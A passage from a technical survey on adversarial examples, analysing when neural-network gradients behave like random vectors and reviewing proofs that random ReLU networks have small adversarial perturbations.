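If the gradient has roughly the same length everywhere on both paths, that length cancels, and $z/L$ equals the average cosine along the straight line. With an average cosine of 0.02, the attacker travels 2% as far. The classification under the minimum-distance rule changes at the halfway point, but if the margins at the two ends are equal and opposite, the attacker also needs only half of $\Delta$, so the ratio is unchanged. This is the counterpart of Tanay and Griffin's formula with $\cos\delta_c$ for a curved function.

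Without the assumption about gradient length, the two integrals give

$$\frac{z}{L} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\nabla g\|\cos\theta_\gamma \text{ on the straight line}}{\text{average of } \|\nabla g\| \text{ on the attacker's path}} .$$

A network could be flat around its training examples and steep between them. If the gradient were five times as long on the straight line as on the attacker's path, an average cosine of 0.02 would give a ratio of 0.1, and the network would be five times as robust as the angle alone suggests. Gao and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. In their experiments on MNIST and ImageNet networks, they measure gradient lengths along the straight line and assume a constant length only along the attacker's much shorter path.

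The argument also assumes that moving down the gradient eventually lowers the margin by $\Delta$. In a ReLU network, however, an attacker can get stuck in a region where the gradient is zero. If the attack succeeds, the straight-line distance to its end point is at most $z$, so $z$ is an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

Both integrals are identities, so they relate fragility to a small cosine but don't explain why training would produce one. Tilting is one possible explanation. Stevinson (2025) argues in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that adversarial vulnerability can be a by-product of another kind of compression, inside the network's representations.

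### One input or a whole distribution

The formulas for the first-order distance, Theorem 7 and the random linear function use only the score and gradient at a single input. They apply directly to a deep network wherever it is nearly linear out to the relevant distance, with the Jacobian at that input replacing the weights.

Many other well-known results about linear classifiers concern a single weight vector that has to classify every input in a distribution. These include results on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) cites Tsipras and colleagues and Javanmard and colleagues, among others, for showing that lowering either a model's ordinary error or its error under attack can raise the other.

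On the data of Theorem 6, a classifier with a single weight vector gives up either some accuracy or most of its robustness. The class means are $a_d$ and $-a_d$, so the nearest centroid classifier uses $a_d$ as its weight vector. This classifier is very robust, because its boundary is about $\sqrt d$ away from each mean. But the other columns aren't exactly perpendicular to $a_d$, and together they add noise to the score with a standard deviation of about $d$, as large as the signal. The classifier therefore gets about 16% of examples wrong. Removing the noise requires weights perpendicular to the other $d-1$ columns, but a perturbation of constant length can fool a classifier with those weights.

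The same conflict doesn't necessarily apply to a deep network that is linear around every input, because the network can have a different gradient at each one. For example, on the same data, a function can score an input by its squared distance to the nearest example labelled $-1$ minus its squared distance to the nearest example labelled $+1$. The squared terms in $x$ cancel, so the score is piecewise linear and some ReLU network can compute it exactly. At a positive example $x_i$, its gradient is $2(x_i - x_j)$, where $x_j$ is the nearest example with the other label. The function classifies every example correctly. At each one, the gradient lies along the line to the nearest opposing example, giving a cosine of 1, and the first-order distance is half the distance to that opposing example. However, the function has a separate piece for each of exponentially many pairs of examples, and nothing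 suggests that ordinary training would find it.

Goodfellow and colleagues similarly wrote in 2014 that a linear model can't be constant near its training points and also give different outputs for different points, but that a network with a hidden layer can do both if it has enough units.

Results about whole distributions would apply more readily to deep networks if a network's gradients were similar at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues conjecture something like this to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another: networks trained on the same data resemble the linear classifier trained on that data. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points. When both models in a comparison were wrong, the linear classifier gave the same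 label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. This is fair evidence of a shared linear component, though only on MNIST. A universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many different inputs, would be a related sign, because a linear classifier has the same worst direction at every input. Barsbey et al. (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, find that the vulnerabilities of compressible networks contribute to such perturbations.

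One can also extend a distribution-wide result to a nonlinear model without using local linearity, by proving it again for that model. Hassani and Javanmard do this for random features regression, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Their labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the attacker may move each input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon$. They let the numbers of parameters, training examples and input dimensions grow in proportion, and derive an exact formula for the error under attack after adversarial training. Having many more parameters than examples generally increases this error. For $\varepsilon \geq 1$, in the settings they plot with three examples per input dimension, the trained model does worse than one that always outputs zero.

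A central step in the proof shows that the random features model is equivalent to a linear model whose features are Gaussian with the same correlations. This equivalence holds for the error averaged over the whole distribution, and its proof requires the first layer to be random and independent of the data. Training the first layer breaks that condition, so the equivalence does not extend to ordinary deep networks.

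## When Jacobian entries can be treated as random and independent

Gao and colleagues get their factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ by treating a deep network's gradients as vectors of independent random numbers. This sounds like one assumption, but it combines five that can hold or fail separately:

- The entries within a row of the Jacobian are independent and have equal variance, so the gradient of a logit has no preferred direction.
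- Different rows are independent, so the gradients of two classes are unrelated.
- The Jacobian is independent of the data, both of the input $x$ itself and of the difference $v$ between examples of two classes.
- Jacobians at different inputs are independent.
- The activation pattern is independent of the weights, so the masks in the product formula for $J(x)$ act like separate random matrices.

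The robustness estimates mostly need the gradient to be independent of the data, which gives the cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ between the gradient and $v$ as long as either is equally likely to point in any direction. Independence between the gradients at nearby inputs would break the local linear model, which only works if those gradients are nearly the same.

### One hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, no biases and a single output:

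$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_{j \text{ on}} a_j w_j .$$

Fix an input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$. Then draw every entry of every $w_j$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and set each $a_j$ to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ by a coin flip.

The random signs give the gradient a mean of zero. They also remove the cross terms between different units from its covariance, which leaves the average of $ww^\top$ over the draws that switch a unit on. The vectors $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and have the same $ww^\top$, and exactly one of them switches the unit on. Counting only active units therefore halves the average:

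$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla f(x)\big) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E[ww^\top] = \frac{1}{2d}\, I .$$

At any width, the entries are exactly uncorrelated and have equal variance. By the central limit theorem, their joint distribution approaches a Gaussian as $m$ grows, so they become independent in the limit.

With Gaussian weights, the result is almost as simple at finite width. The weights of an active unit tend to point towards $x$, because $w_j \cdot x > 0$, but the random sign of $a_j$ removes this bias, so $a_j w_j$ is a Gaussian vector (scaled by $1/\sqrt m$). Given that $k$ units are active, the gradient is exactly Gaussian with covariance $(k/m)\,I/d$, so its entries depend on each other only through $k$. For $m = 1{,}000$, the correlation between the squares of two entries is about 0.0005.

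The random output signs are essential. If every $a_j$ were $+1/\sqrt m$, the output could never be negative, and no perturbation could change its sign. The mean gradient would also point along $x$, with length $\sqrt{m/(2\pi d)}$. For $m = 1{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the cosine between the gradient and the input would be about 0.31, compared with 0.018 for a random direction.

### Replacing the masks by coin flips

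In a deeper network, each mask depends on all the weights below it. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence as a major obstacle to analysing the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues get around it by showing, in their Lemma 2.1, that at one fixed nonzero input, replacing every mask with a diagonal matrix of independent fair coin flips leaves the distribution of the gradient unchanged.

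The proof is short for one hidden layer. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix of random signs, and write $\overset{d}{=}$ for "has the same distribution as". Then

$$W_2\, D(W_1x)\, W_1 \;\overset{d}{=}\; W_2\, D(SW_1x)\, SW_1 \;\overset{d}{=}\; W_2 S\, D(SW_1x)\, SW_1 \;=\; W_2\, D(SW_1x)\, W_1 .$$

The first step flips the signs of the incoming weights of randomly chosen units, and the second flips the signs of their outgoing weights. Neither step changes the distribution if the weights are symmetric around zero. In the last step the two copies of $S$ cancel, since diagonal matrices commute and $S^2 = I$. Each unit is on exactly when its random sign in $S$ matches the sign of its weighted sum, which has probability 1/2 whatever the weights are. So the mask in the final expression is independent of $W_1$ and $W_2$. For deeper networks, Bartlett and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer.

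The lemma requires the entries of each weight matrix to be independent draws from a symmetric distribution, which need not be Gaussian. Sparse random weights qualify because the lemma uses a separate coin flip whenever a unit's weighted sum is exactly zero. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved a version that allows symmetric biases but excludes distributions that put positive probability on any single value. Dirksen and colleagues extend the later lemma to symmetric biases and to products in which each layer's mask comes from a different input.

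The masks and weights remain dependent. The true hidden vector $D W_1 x$ has no negative entries, but with a coin-flip mask about a quarter of them would be negative. Replacing the true masks with coin flips is valid only for the full product, when it ends in a layer with symmetric weights, or for the norm of a partial product. It doesn't give the joint distribution of the gradients at two inputs, because flipping the signs of a unit's weights affects its mask at both. It also fails after training, which makes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights dependent, so flipping the signs of only one set changes their joint distribution.

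### How depth changes the gradient's length

With coin-flip masks, the gradient of a deep network is $u W_1$, where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix and the row vector $u$ is the product of the masks and later weight matrices, which is independent of $W_1$. If the entries of $W_1$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/d$, then for a given $u$ the entries of the gradient are independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\|u\|/\sqrt d$. But $\|u\|$ is also random and affects every entry, so the entries are uncorrelated but dependent. If one entry is large, the others are more likely to be large too.

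This dependence doesn't affect the gradient's direction. Bartlett and colleagues use the fact that, given its length, the gradient is uniformly distributed over a sphere. In a network without biases, the first-order distance from a given input depends only on that direction, so it has exactly the same distribution as for the random linear function, with a median of about 0.67, at any depth and width. (This says nothing about whether the true distance is close to it.)

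Hanin and Nica work out how much the length varies. They fix a unit vector $q$ in the input space and show that $\|Jq\|^2$, divided by its mean, is approximately log-normal. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, its logarithm is close to a normal variable with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance

$$\beta = 5\sum_l \frac{1}{n_l},$$

where $n_l$ is the width of layer $l$. The 5 has a simple explanation. In a layer of width $n$, the number of active units fluctuates around $n/2$, which contributes a relative variance of $1/n$. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with $n/2$ entries contributes another $4/n$. A linear Gaussian network has no masks, so its factor is 2 instead of 5, and $\|Jq\|^2$ is exactly a product of independent chi-squared variables. For other weight distributions, Hanin and Nica's $\beta$ has one extra term, which depends on the fourth moment of the weights and is largest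 when $q$ is concentrated on a few input coordinates.

The same count, run backwards from the output, gives nearly the same variance for the length of a single gradient. Ten hidden layers of width 1,000 have $\beta = 0.05$, so the length varies by about 11% from one random draw of the weights to another. For 50 layers of width 100, $\beta$ is 2.5, and a one-standard-deviation change multiplies or divides the length by about 2.2. These fluctuations depend on the ratio of depth to width, so they vanish as the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, which is why they don't appear in infinite-width theories.

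### Dependence between classes

Suppose that each class has its own random output weights. The rows of the Jacobian are then uncorrelated, but they share all the layers below the output. Given those layers, each row is a random combination of the same vectors. For a network with $H$ hidden layers of width $n$, a moment calculation with coin-flip masks gives

$$\text{typical cosine between two rows} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2H}{n} + \frac1d} .$$

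If the rows of the Jacobian were independent, the cosine similarity between two of them would typically have a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 for $d = 3{,}072$. One hidden layer of width 1,000 raises this to 0.048, and ten such layers raise it to 0.14. Whether the similarity is positive or negative is a matter of chance.

The singular values of the Jacobian show the same effect. If a square matrix has independent entries and is scaled so that its squared singular values average 1, the variance of those squared values is also 1. After $H$ wide ReLU layers, the variance is $2H$, because each Gaussian matrix adds 1 and each ReLU mask adds 1. At least half the singular values are close to zero because the last mask removes half the dimensions. The calculation relies on treating the masks as independent of the weights, which *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*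 (2019) justifies for the moments that determine the singular values of a wide network.

Dependence between rows doesn't invalidate the $\sqrt{d/2}$ estimate for these random networks. With a Gaussian first layer, the plane spanned by two rows is equally likely to have any orientation, even if the rows are correlated, and the projection argument depends only on this. Margin gradients would be correlated even if the rows weren't, because the gradient of the predicted class is part of the margin gradient for every rival class. If the rows are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between the margin gradients for two rivals is 1/2.

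### The gradient independence assumption

For architectures with shared weights, or with operations other than ReLU, theorists have long used a rougher shortcut called the gradient independence assumption. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) describes it as treating the $W^\top$ in the backward pass as independent of the $W$ in the forward pass, for any weight matrix $W$. This is literally false, since both passes use the same numbers. The backward pass multiplies each row of $W$ by the slope of the corresponding unit, and this slope depends on that same row.

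Yang proves that the shortcut still gives the correct neural tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width if the network passes the Simple GIA Check. This check requires the output weights to have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. It works because $W$ can interact with its transpose only through a path that passes the output layer, and random output weights with mean zero cancel those interactions on average. The theorem covers convolutional and recurrent networks, batch normalisation and attention. In Yang's simulations of a recurrent network, a transformer and a batch-normalised network, at widths from 64 to 8,192, the measured kernels agree with the calculated limits.

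Yang also gives a counterexample, a network that fails the check and for which the assumption gives a wrong answer. A lemma in *Tensor Programs III* (2020) helps explain why. If $A$ is a polynomial in $W$ and $W^\top$, then multiplying a vector $v$ that doesn't depend on $W$ by $A$ gives $\tau v$ plus independent noise, where $\tau$ is the average diagonal entry of $A$. For $A = W$, $\tau$ is zero and the product is only noise, but for $A = W^\top W$, where the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$, $\tau$ is 1 and the product is $v$ plus noise.

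This matters even in a simple network such as $f(x) = \tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$, where $W$ is a square matrix and the output sums the squares of the hidden units with fixed weights of 1/2. The gradient is $W^\top W x$, which equals $x$ plus noise of about the same length, so its cosine similarity with $x$ is about 0.71. Replacing $W^\top$ with an independent copy would leave only the noise and give a predicted cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$.

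Even where Yang's condition holds, it justifies the shortcut only for particular averages, not for the Jacobian as a whole. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the shortcut only for the covariance of gradients and the tangent kernel at infinite width. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) gives the related rule that the vectors in a wide random network have roughly independent coordinates. But those coordinates correspond to hidden units, so the rule does not directly cover the entries in a row of the Jacobian, which correspond to pixels.

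### Gradients at two inputs

Go back to the network with one hidden layer, and take two inputs $x$ and $y$ at an angle $\varphi$. A unit contributes to the average of $\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(y)$ only if it is on at both, which has probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. It is on at $x$ alone with probability 1/2. In high dimension and at large width, the cosine between the gradients is therefore

$$\cos\big(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(y)\big) \approx \frac{\pi - \varphi}{\pi} .$$

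Gradients at different inputs aren't independent, even in the simplest random network. Perpendicular inputs have gradients with a cosine of 0.5, because they share half of their active units, and only opposite inputs have unrelated gradients. Real images are less than 90° apart, since their pixel values aren't negative. Two images whose pixels are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 are about 41° apart, and their gradients have a cosine of 0.77.

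Depth weakens the correlation. In Yang's formula for the covariance of gradients, each ReLU layer multiplies the cosine by another factor of $(\pi-\varphi)/\pi$, with $\varphi$ now the angle between the two hidden vectors entering that layer. This angle changes along the way. Bartlett and colleagues give the rule for networks without biases: an angle $\varphi$ before a random ReLU layer becomes an angle $\varphi'$ after it, with

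$$\cos\varphi' = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\pi} + \Big(1 - \frac{\varphi}{\pi}\Big)\cos\varphi .$$

The angle shrinks at every layer, so each new layer reduces the correlation less than the one before.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) derive a much faster decay. They assume that, in every layer, half the units are on for each of two inputs and a quarter are on for both. The correlation between gradients then halves at every layer, reaching $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. For networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no batch normalisation, the correlation is $(3/4)^L$.

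| Hidden layers | Random network, perpendicular inputs, angles updated by layer | Balduzzi and colleagues, feedforward | Balduzzi and colleagues, with skip connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The two feedforward columns differ because one assumes that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs, which means the hidden vectors stay perpendicular at every layer. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this assumption on 100 random networks with 100 units per layer and found that it holds on average with batch normalisation, which centres and rescales each unit's inputs. Without batch normalisation, the share of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth, as the angle formula predicts. The exponential decay therefore applies to batch-normalised networks, and correlations decay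 much more slowly in plain ones.

Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect by giving random networks a single number as input and computing the slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer of 200 units, the slopes resembled Brownian motion, in which neighbouring values are close. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise. Skip connections preserve much more structure. With batch normalisation, and with each layer's contribution scaled by 0.1, they predict a typical correlation of 0.7 after 100 layers. Their analysis applies to untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training.

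The local linear model would be unreliable if gradients behaved like white noise over short distances. With $d = 3{,}072$, the angle between two inputs separated by the median first-order distance of 0.67 is only 0.012 radians. According to the plain-network formulas, the gradient changes over this distance by about 9% of its length with one hidden layer, 27% with ten and 78% with a hundred. These figures apply to a direction fixed in advance, and an attacker may find one in which the gradient changes more. The figures suggest that the linear model can work in shallow random networks, even though it fails over longer distances, and that it becomes unreliable at around a hundred layers.

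The local linear model fails at extreme depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide random network with at least $d^3$ layers very likely has the same sign at every input. The gradient at a fixed input still points in a uniformly random direction, so the first-order distance still has a median of 0.67, even though very likely no perturbation changes the label. A uniformly random gradient direction is therefore not evidence that the local linear model is accurate.

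### Independence from the data

In a random network with fully connected Gaussian layers, the gradient at a fixed input is independent of the data because $x$ and $v$ are fixed before the weights are drawn. The gradient's direction is uniform, so its cosine with $x$ or $v$ is usually small. This argument fails if someone uses the weights to choose the input. For example, if a bias-free network is differentiable at the point on the sphere $\|x\| = \sqrt d$ where its output is largest, its gradient there is parallel to $x$, with a cosine of 1 instead of 0.018.

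The gradient's length is less sensitive to this kind of choice. For wide networks without biases and with $L$ hidden layers, Dirksen and colleagues show that the longest gradient over all inputs is only $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ times as long as a typical one, up to a constant factor.

Adversarial training also uses inputs that depend on the weights. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) point out that earlier mean-field theories, which treat the units of a wide network as Gaussian, could not handle this dependence or the distribution of the whole Jacobian. They propose a framework that handles both, but it is validated only for the early stages of training.

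Ordinary training breaks the independence as well, and a single step is enough to see how. In the one-hidden-layer network, a gradient step that raises the output at a training input $x$ adds a multiple of $a_j x$ to the weights of each active unit. If the step raises the output by $\Delta$ and switches no units, it changes the gradient at $x$ by

$$\frac{\Delta}{d}\,x ,$$

which has length $\Delta/\sqrt d$. For $\Delta = 1$, this is about as large as the component along $x$ that the gradient already had by chance. One step would therefore be hard to detect from the size of the cosine, but the sign of the change is no longer random. The step also adds part of the same vector to the gradients at other inputs, because they share active units. Over many training examples, the contributions along directions that distinguish the classes can add up. How large they become in real networks is a question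 for measurement.

### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks can have preferred directions before any training. Suppose a network first averages its input over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. All four pixels in a block then have the same gradient entry, whatever the later layers do, so the gradient lies in a space of $d/4$ dimensions. Differences between natural images also lie mostly in this space, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The typical cosine between the gradient and such a difference is then about $2/\sqrt d$, twice the usual value, even though the weights are independent of the data.

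Sharing weights has a stronger effect. If a network slides one random filter over an image and averages the outputs over all positions, with no ReLU, each pixel away from the borders is multiplied by every filter weight exactly once. Its gradient entry is therefore proportional to the sum of the filter weights. These pixels all have the same entry, so the network responds only to their average brightness.

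Adding ReLUs before the average weakens this correlation, because the filter is on at some positions and off at others, but it also creates a dependence on the input. For a large image of white noise, the average ReLU output hardly depends on how the pixels are arranged. It is close to a constant times the norm of the image, so the gradient has a substantial component along the image. With many random filters that are large but much smaller than the image, each with a random output sign, the root-mean-square cosine between gradient and input is about 0.5 for any $d$. The coin-flip lemma doesn't apply because each filter is used at every position, so flipping its sign switches all of those positions together.

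This is a toy network with an artificial input, and real architectures have many layers and trained filters. Still, it shows that the $1/\sqrt d$ cosine depends on the architecture as well as on random weights.

| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries within a row | Fully connected networks with Gaussian weights, at a fixed input, apart from a shared random length | Pooling and shared filters, which correlate the entries of different pixels |
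| Rows for different classes | Uncorrelated if the output weights are independent with mean zero; nearly independent if the network is wide compared with its depth | Deep, narrow networks, where the typical cosine is $\sqrt{2H/n + 1/d}$ |
| Jacobian and data | Fully connected Gaussian networks, for data fixed before the weights | Training; inputs chosen by looking at the weights; output weights that all have the same sign; filters followed by ReLUs and global averaging |
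| Jacobians at different inputs | Approximately, in deep feedforward networks with batch normalisation | Shallow networks, where perpendicular inputs give a cosine of 0.5; any inputs close enough for the linear model to work |
| Masks and weights | In distribution, at one input, for independent symmetric weights (Bartlett and colleagues); for the tangent kernel of wide networks that pass Yang's check | Two inputs considered jointly; networks that fail the check; trained networks |

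## Proofs for networks with random weights

If the gradient points in a random direction, the first-order distance is tiny compared with the input's length. This doesn't prove that an adversarial perturbation exists, because the local linear model could be wrong at that distance. Since 2020, several groups have proved that one exists, most of them by showing that the linear model is accurate there. They study networks with a single output whose sign is the label. The input is fixed in advance, and the probabilities are over the random draw of the weights.

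### Three bounds

Most of the proofs combine three facts about an input $x$ with, say, $f(x) > 0$:

- The output at $x$ is at most $A$.
- The gradient at $x$ has length at least $B$.
- The gradient changes by at most $B/2$ anywhere within a distance of $2A/B$ from $x$.

Moving from $x$ straight against the gradient then lowers the output by at least $B/2$ per unit of distance, so the output reaches zero within a distance of $2A/B$. If $A$ and $B$ don't depend on the dimension $d$ and the input has length $\sqrt d$, this distance is of order $1/\sqrt d$ times the input's length.

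The first two bounds concern a single input and follow from standard results on sums of independent random numbers. The third is harder to prove because an attacker sees the weights before choosing a point in the ball, so the bound has to hold at every point in the ball at once. Analyzing the walk doesn't require a bound this strong, since the ball contains many directions that the walk never takes. But because the third bound covers the whole ball, it also rules out perturbations much shorter than the first-order distance.

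### One hidden layer

The proofs start with Daniely and Shacham's *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their proof covers networks of any constant depth but requires each layer to be far narrower than the one before it, so a single hidden layer's width must be a vanishing fraction of the input dimension $d$. They conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary, and Bubeck and colleagues confirmed it for one hidden layer. They showed that a single step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the network's output, for widths up to $e^{o(d)}$ with smooth activations and about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ with ReLU.

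The smooth case shows where the limit on width comes from. Take one perturbation of length $R$ and one unit direction $v$, and ask how much the gradient changes along $v$. The answer is a sum over the hidden units with random signs, and its typical size is $R/d$. To cover every perturbation and every $v$, Bubeck and colleagues lay a grid over both, with roughly $e^{2d\log(Rk)}$ points. The largest of that many random sums exceeds a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{d \log (Rk)}$, so the gradient changes by at most about

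$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(Rk)}{d}} .$$

This vanishes as long as $\log k$ is small compared with $d$. The width matters only because the proof needs a finer grid for a wider network, and Bubeck and colleagues suggest that a more direct argument might remove the limit on width.

With ReLUs, the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, so the proof has to count the units that switch. For narrow layers, a refinement of Daniely and Shacham's argument does this without a grid. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the units' weighted sums by $W\delta$, whose squared length is at most $\|W\|^2 R^2$. The units that need the least change to switch are those whose sums are already close to zero. For $d = 3{,}072$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $R = 0.67$, the bound is about 1.1, which lets an attacker switch at most about 130 units, whereas a direction fixed in advance switches about 4. If the contributions of those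 130 units pointed in unrelated directions, the gradient would change by about half its length. But the attacker can choose units whose contributions partly line up, and Bubeck and colleagues bound this effect by considering all subsets of that size.

In layers much wider than $d$, enough units switch for the alignment to become a problem, so the proof uses a grid again. It must also handle the microscopic scale separately, by showing that at most $4d$ units switch between a perturbation and the nearest grid point.

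These bounds are uninformative at realistic sizes. For a ReLU layer of 10 million units with ImageNet's input dimension, the first term of the wide-layer bound alone allows the gradient to change by about 25 within a distance of 1, but the gradient's length is only about 0.7. The behaviour they describe nevertheless appears in small networks. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each choice of width and depth and tried 100 random inputs on each. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $k$ above 50, a gradient step changed the sign every time. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper networks needed larger $d$ and $k$. The step size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as $d$ and $k$ grew.

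Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for ReLU, one can replace the gradient with the direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$, which is the same for every input. This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, so the network is the sum of a linear function, whose gradient points in this direction, and a function that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A step in this direction changes the output at about 71% of the rate of a step along the network's gradient, so the perturbation must be about 41% longer to have the same effect. These random networks thus have universal adversarial perturbations, up to a choice of sign.

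### Constant depth

Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number $H$ of hidden layers. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest widths, counting the input as a layer. If $d_{\min}$ exceeds a certain power of $\log d_{\max}$, then for any fixed nonzero $x$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a step along the gradient changes the sign of the output, and the step's length relative to $\|x\|$ is at most

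$$C^{H}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}} .$$

The output is at least as large in magnitude after the step as before it. Widths that are polynomials of one another satisfy the condition once they are large enough.

The proof begins with the output and gradient at $x$. With coin-flip masks in place of the true ones, the gradient becomes a product of independent Gaussian matrices. Its length is then very likely at least $2^{-(H+1)}$, and the output is at most a constant times $2^H\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. Dividing one bound by the other is what makes the theorem's constant exponential in depth. The actual first-order distance doesn't grow with depth. (The printed proof also takes a step that is longer than the theorem allows by a factor of $\log d$, but a constant multiple is enough.)

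Next comes the change in the gradient between $x$ and a nearby point $y$. Replacing the masks $D_j(x)$ with $D_j(y)$ one layer at a time gives the layer-by-layer sum mentioned earlier:

$$\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \underbrace{W_{H+1} D_H(x) W_H \cdots D_{j+1}(x) W_{j+1}}_{\text{layers above } j}\,\big(D_j(x) - D_j(y)\big)\, W_j\, \underbrace{D_{j-1}(y) W_{j-1}\cdots D_1(y) W_1}_{\text{layers below } j} .$$

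With two hidden layers, for example, the sum has two terms. In one, only the first layer's mask changes, and the second mask is taken at $x$. In the other, only the second layer's mask changes, and the first is taken at $y$. The term for layer $j$ is small if the layers below $j$ don't stretch the ball around $x$ too much, few units in layer $j$ switch, and the row vector from the layers above $j$ isn't concentrated on those units. The last condition follows from the coin-flip lemma, which shows that the row vector's direction is uniformly random.

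The narrowest layer matters because the bounds have to hold for every $y$ in the ball. Covering a ball in $D$ dimensions takes a number of grid points exponential in $D$, and making the bound for a random layer of width $n$ hold at all of them loosens it by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{D/n}$, up to logarithms. Suppose an input of dimension 3,072 passes through hidden layers of widths 2,000, 100 and 1,000. With a grid over the input space, the bound for the layer of width 100 loosens by a factor of about 5.5. This loosening occurs only once. A grid over the input would still be far too large for the next layer, but the 100 units map the ball into a space of 100 dimensions, and a grid over its image there is small enough for the 1,000 units that follow. Bartlett and colleagues call the narrowest layer before layer $j$ its bottleneck. They cut the network at successive bottlenecks and lay a new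 grid at each.

Within each segment, the proof uses Daniely and Shacham's count of switching units for layers comparable in width to the bottleneck, and the method of Bubeck and colleagues for much wider layers. This shows that the gradient changes by a vanishing amount throughout a ball of radius $\sqrt{d_{\min}}$ divided by a power of $H\log d_{\max}$. The local linear model is therefore asymptotically exact at the distance where the sign changes.

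This asymptotic result is proved only for networks with $d_{\min} \ge (CH\log d_{\max})^{240H}\log(1/\delta)$, which requires a width of about $10^{780}$ even with one hidden layer, equal widths and $C = 1$. Given the experiments above, the exponent is clearly a product of the proof and not a real threshold, but the theorem gives no estimate of how linear a random network of practical size is.

### Very deep random networks

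Some limit on depth is necessary, because wide random networks with $H \ge d^3$ hidden layers very likely have the same sign at every input. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires all hidden layers to have the same width, between $(Hd)^{20}$ and $e^{\sqrt H}$. For large enough $d$, with probability at least 0.9, every pair of unit-length inputs then satisfies

$$\frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}} .$$

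The output is therefore nearly constant on the sphere.

The cause is that the angle between two inputs shrinks from layer to layer. A small angle $\varphi$ becomes about $\varphi - \varphi^2/(3\pi)$, so after a large number $H$ of layers the angle is roughly $3\pi/H$, almost regardless of its initial value. After 100 layers, any two inputs that began well apart are only about 5° from each other, which makes them hard to distinguish at the last layer.

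The gradient at a fixed input still has a large norm in such a network, even though the function is nearly constant. This is possible because the function fluctuates over very short distances. It can be steep at a point and then level off or turn back before its value changes much.

Bartlett and colleagues say they don't know how sensitivity falls with depth between constant depth and $d^3$ layers. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, add that the deep example is special because its output has the same sign everywhere. A deep network that gave each sign to a substantial fraction of inputs would have adversarial examples for purely geometric reasons, but a single gradient step might fail to find them because the function becomes rougher with depth.

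### Linearity along the gradient only

The limits on width were puzzling because they seemed to leave open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones. Montanari and Wu remove these limits with a theorem that covers fully connected networks of constant depth and any widths that grow without bound as $d$ does. The activation must be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

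They manage this by proving less. Instead of showing that the gradient is nearly constant in a ball, they show only that the output is nearly linear along the path the attacker takes. The difficulty is that this path depends on the weights, so one can't treat it as a direction fixed in advance. With one hidden layer, however, the on/off pattern and the slopes of the units at $x$ depend on the first weight matrix $W$ only through $Wx$. Given $Wx$, the part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is still a fresh Gaussian matrix. This gives an exact formula for the gradient,

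$$\nabla f(x) = \alpha_\parallel\, x + \alpha_\perp\, z_\perp ,$$

where $z_\perp$ is a standard Gaussian vector with its component along $x$ removed, $\alpha_\parallel$ is of order $1/d$ and $\alpha_\perp$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the part along $x$ has a length of only about $1/\sqrt d$, and the rest has a length of order 1.

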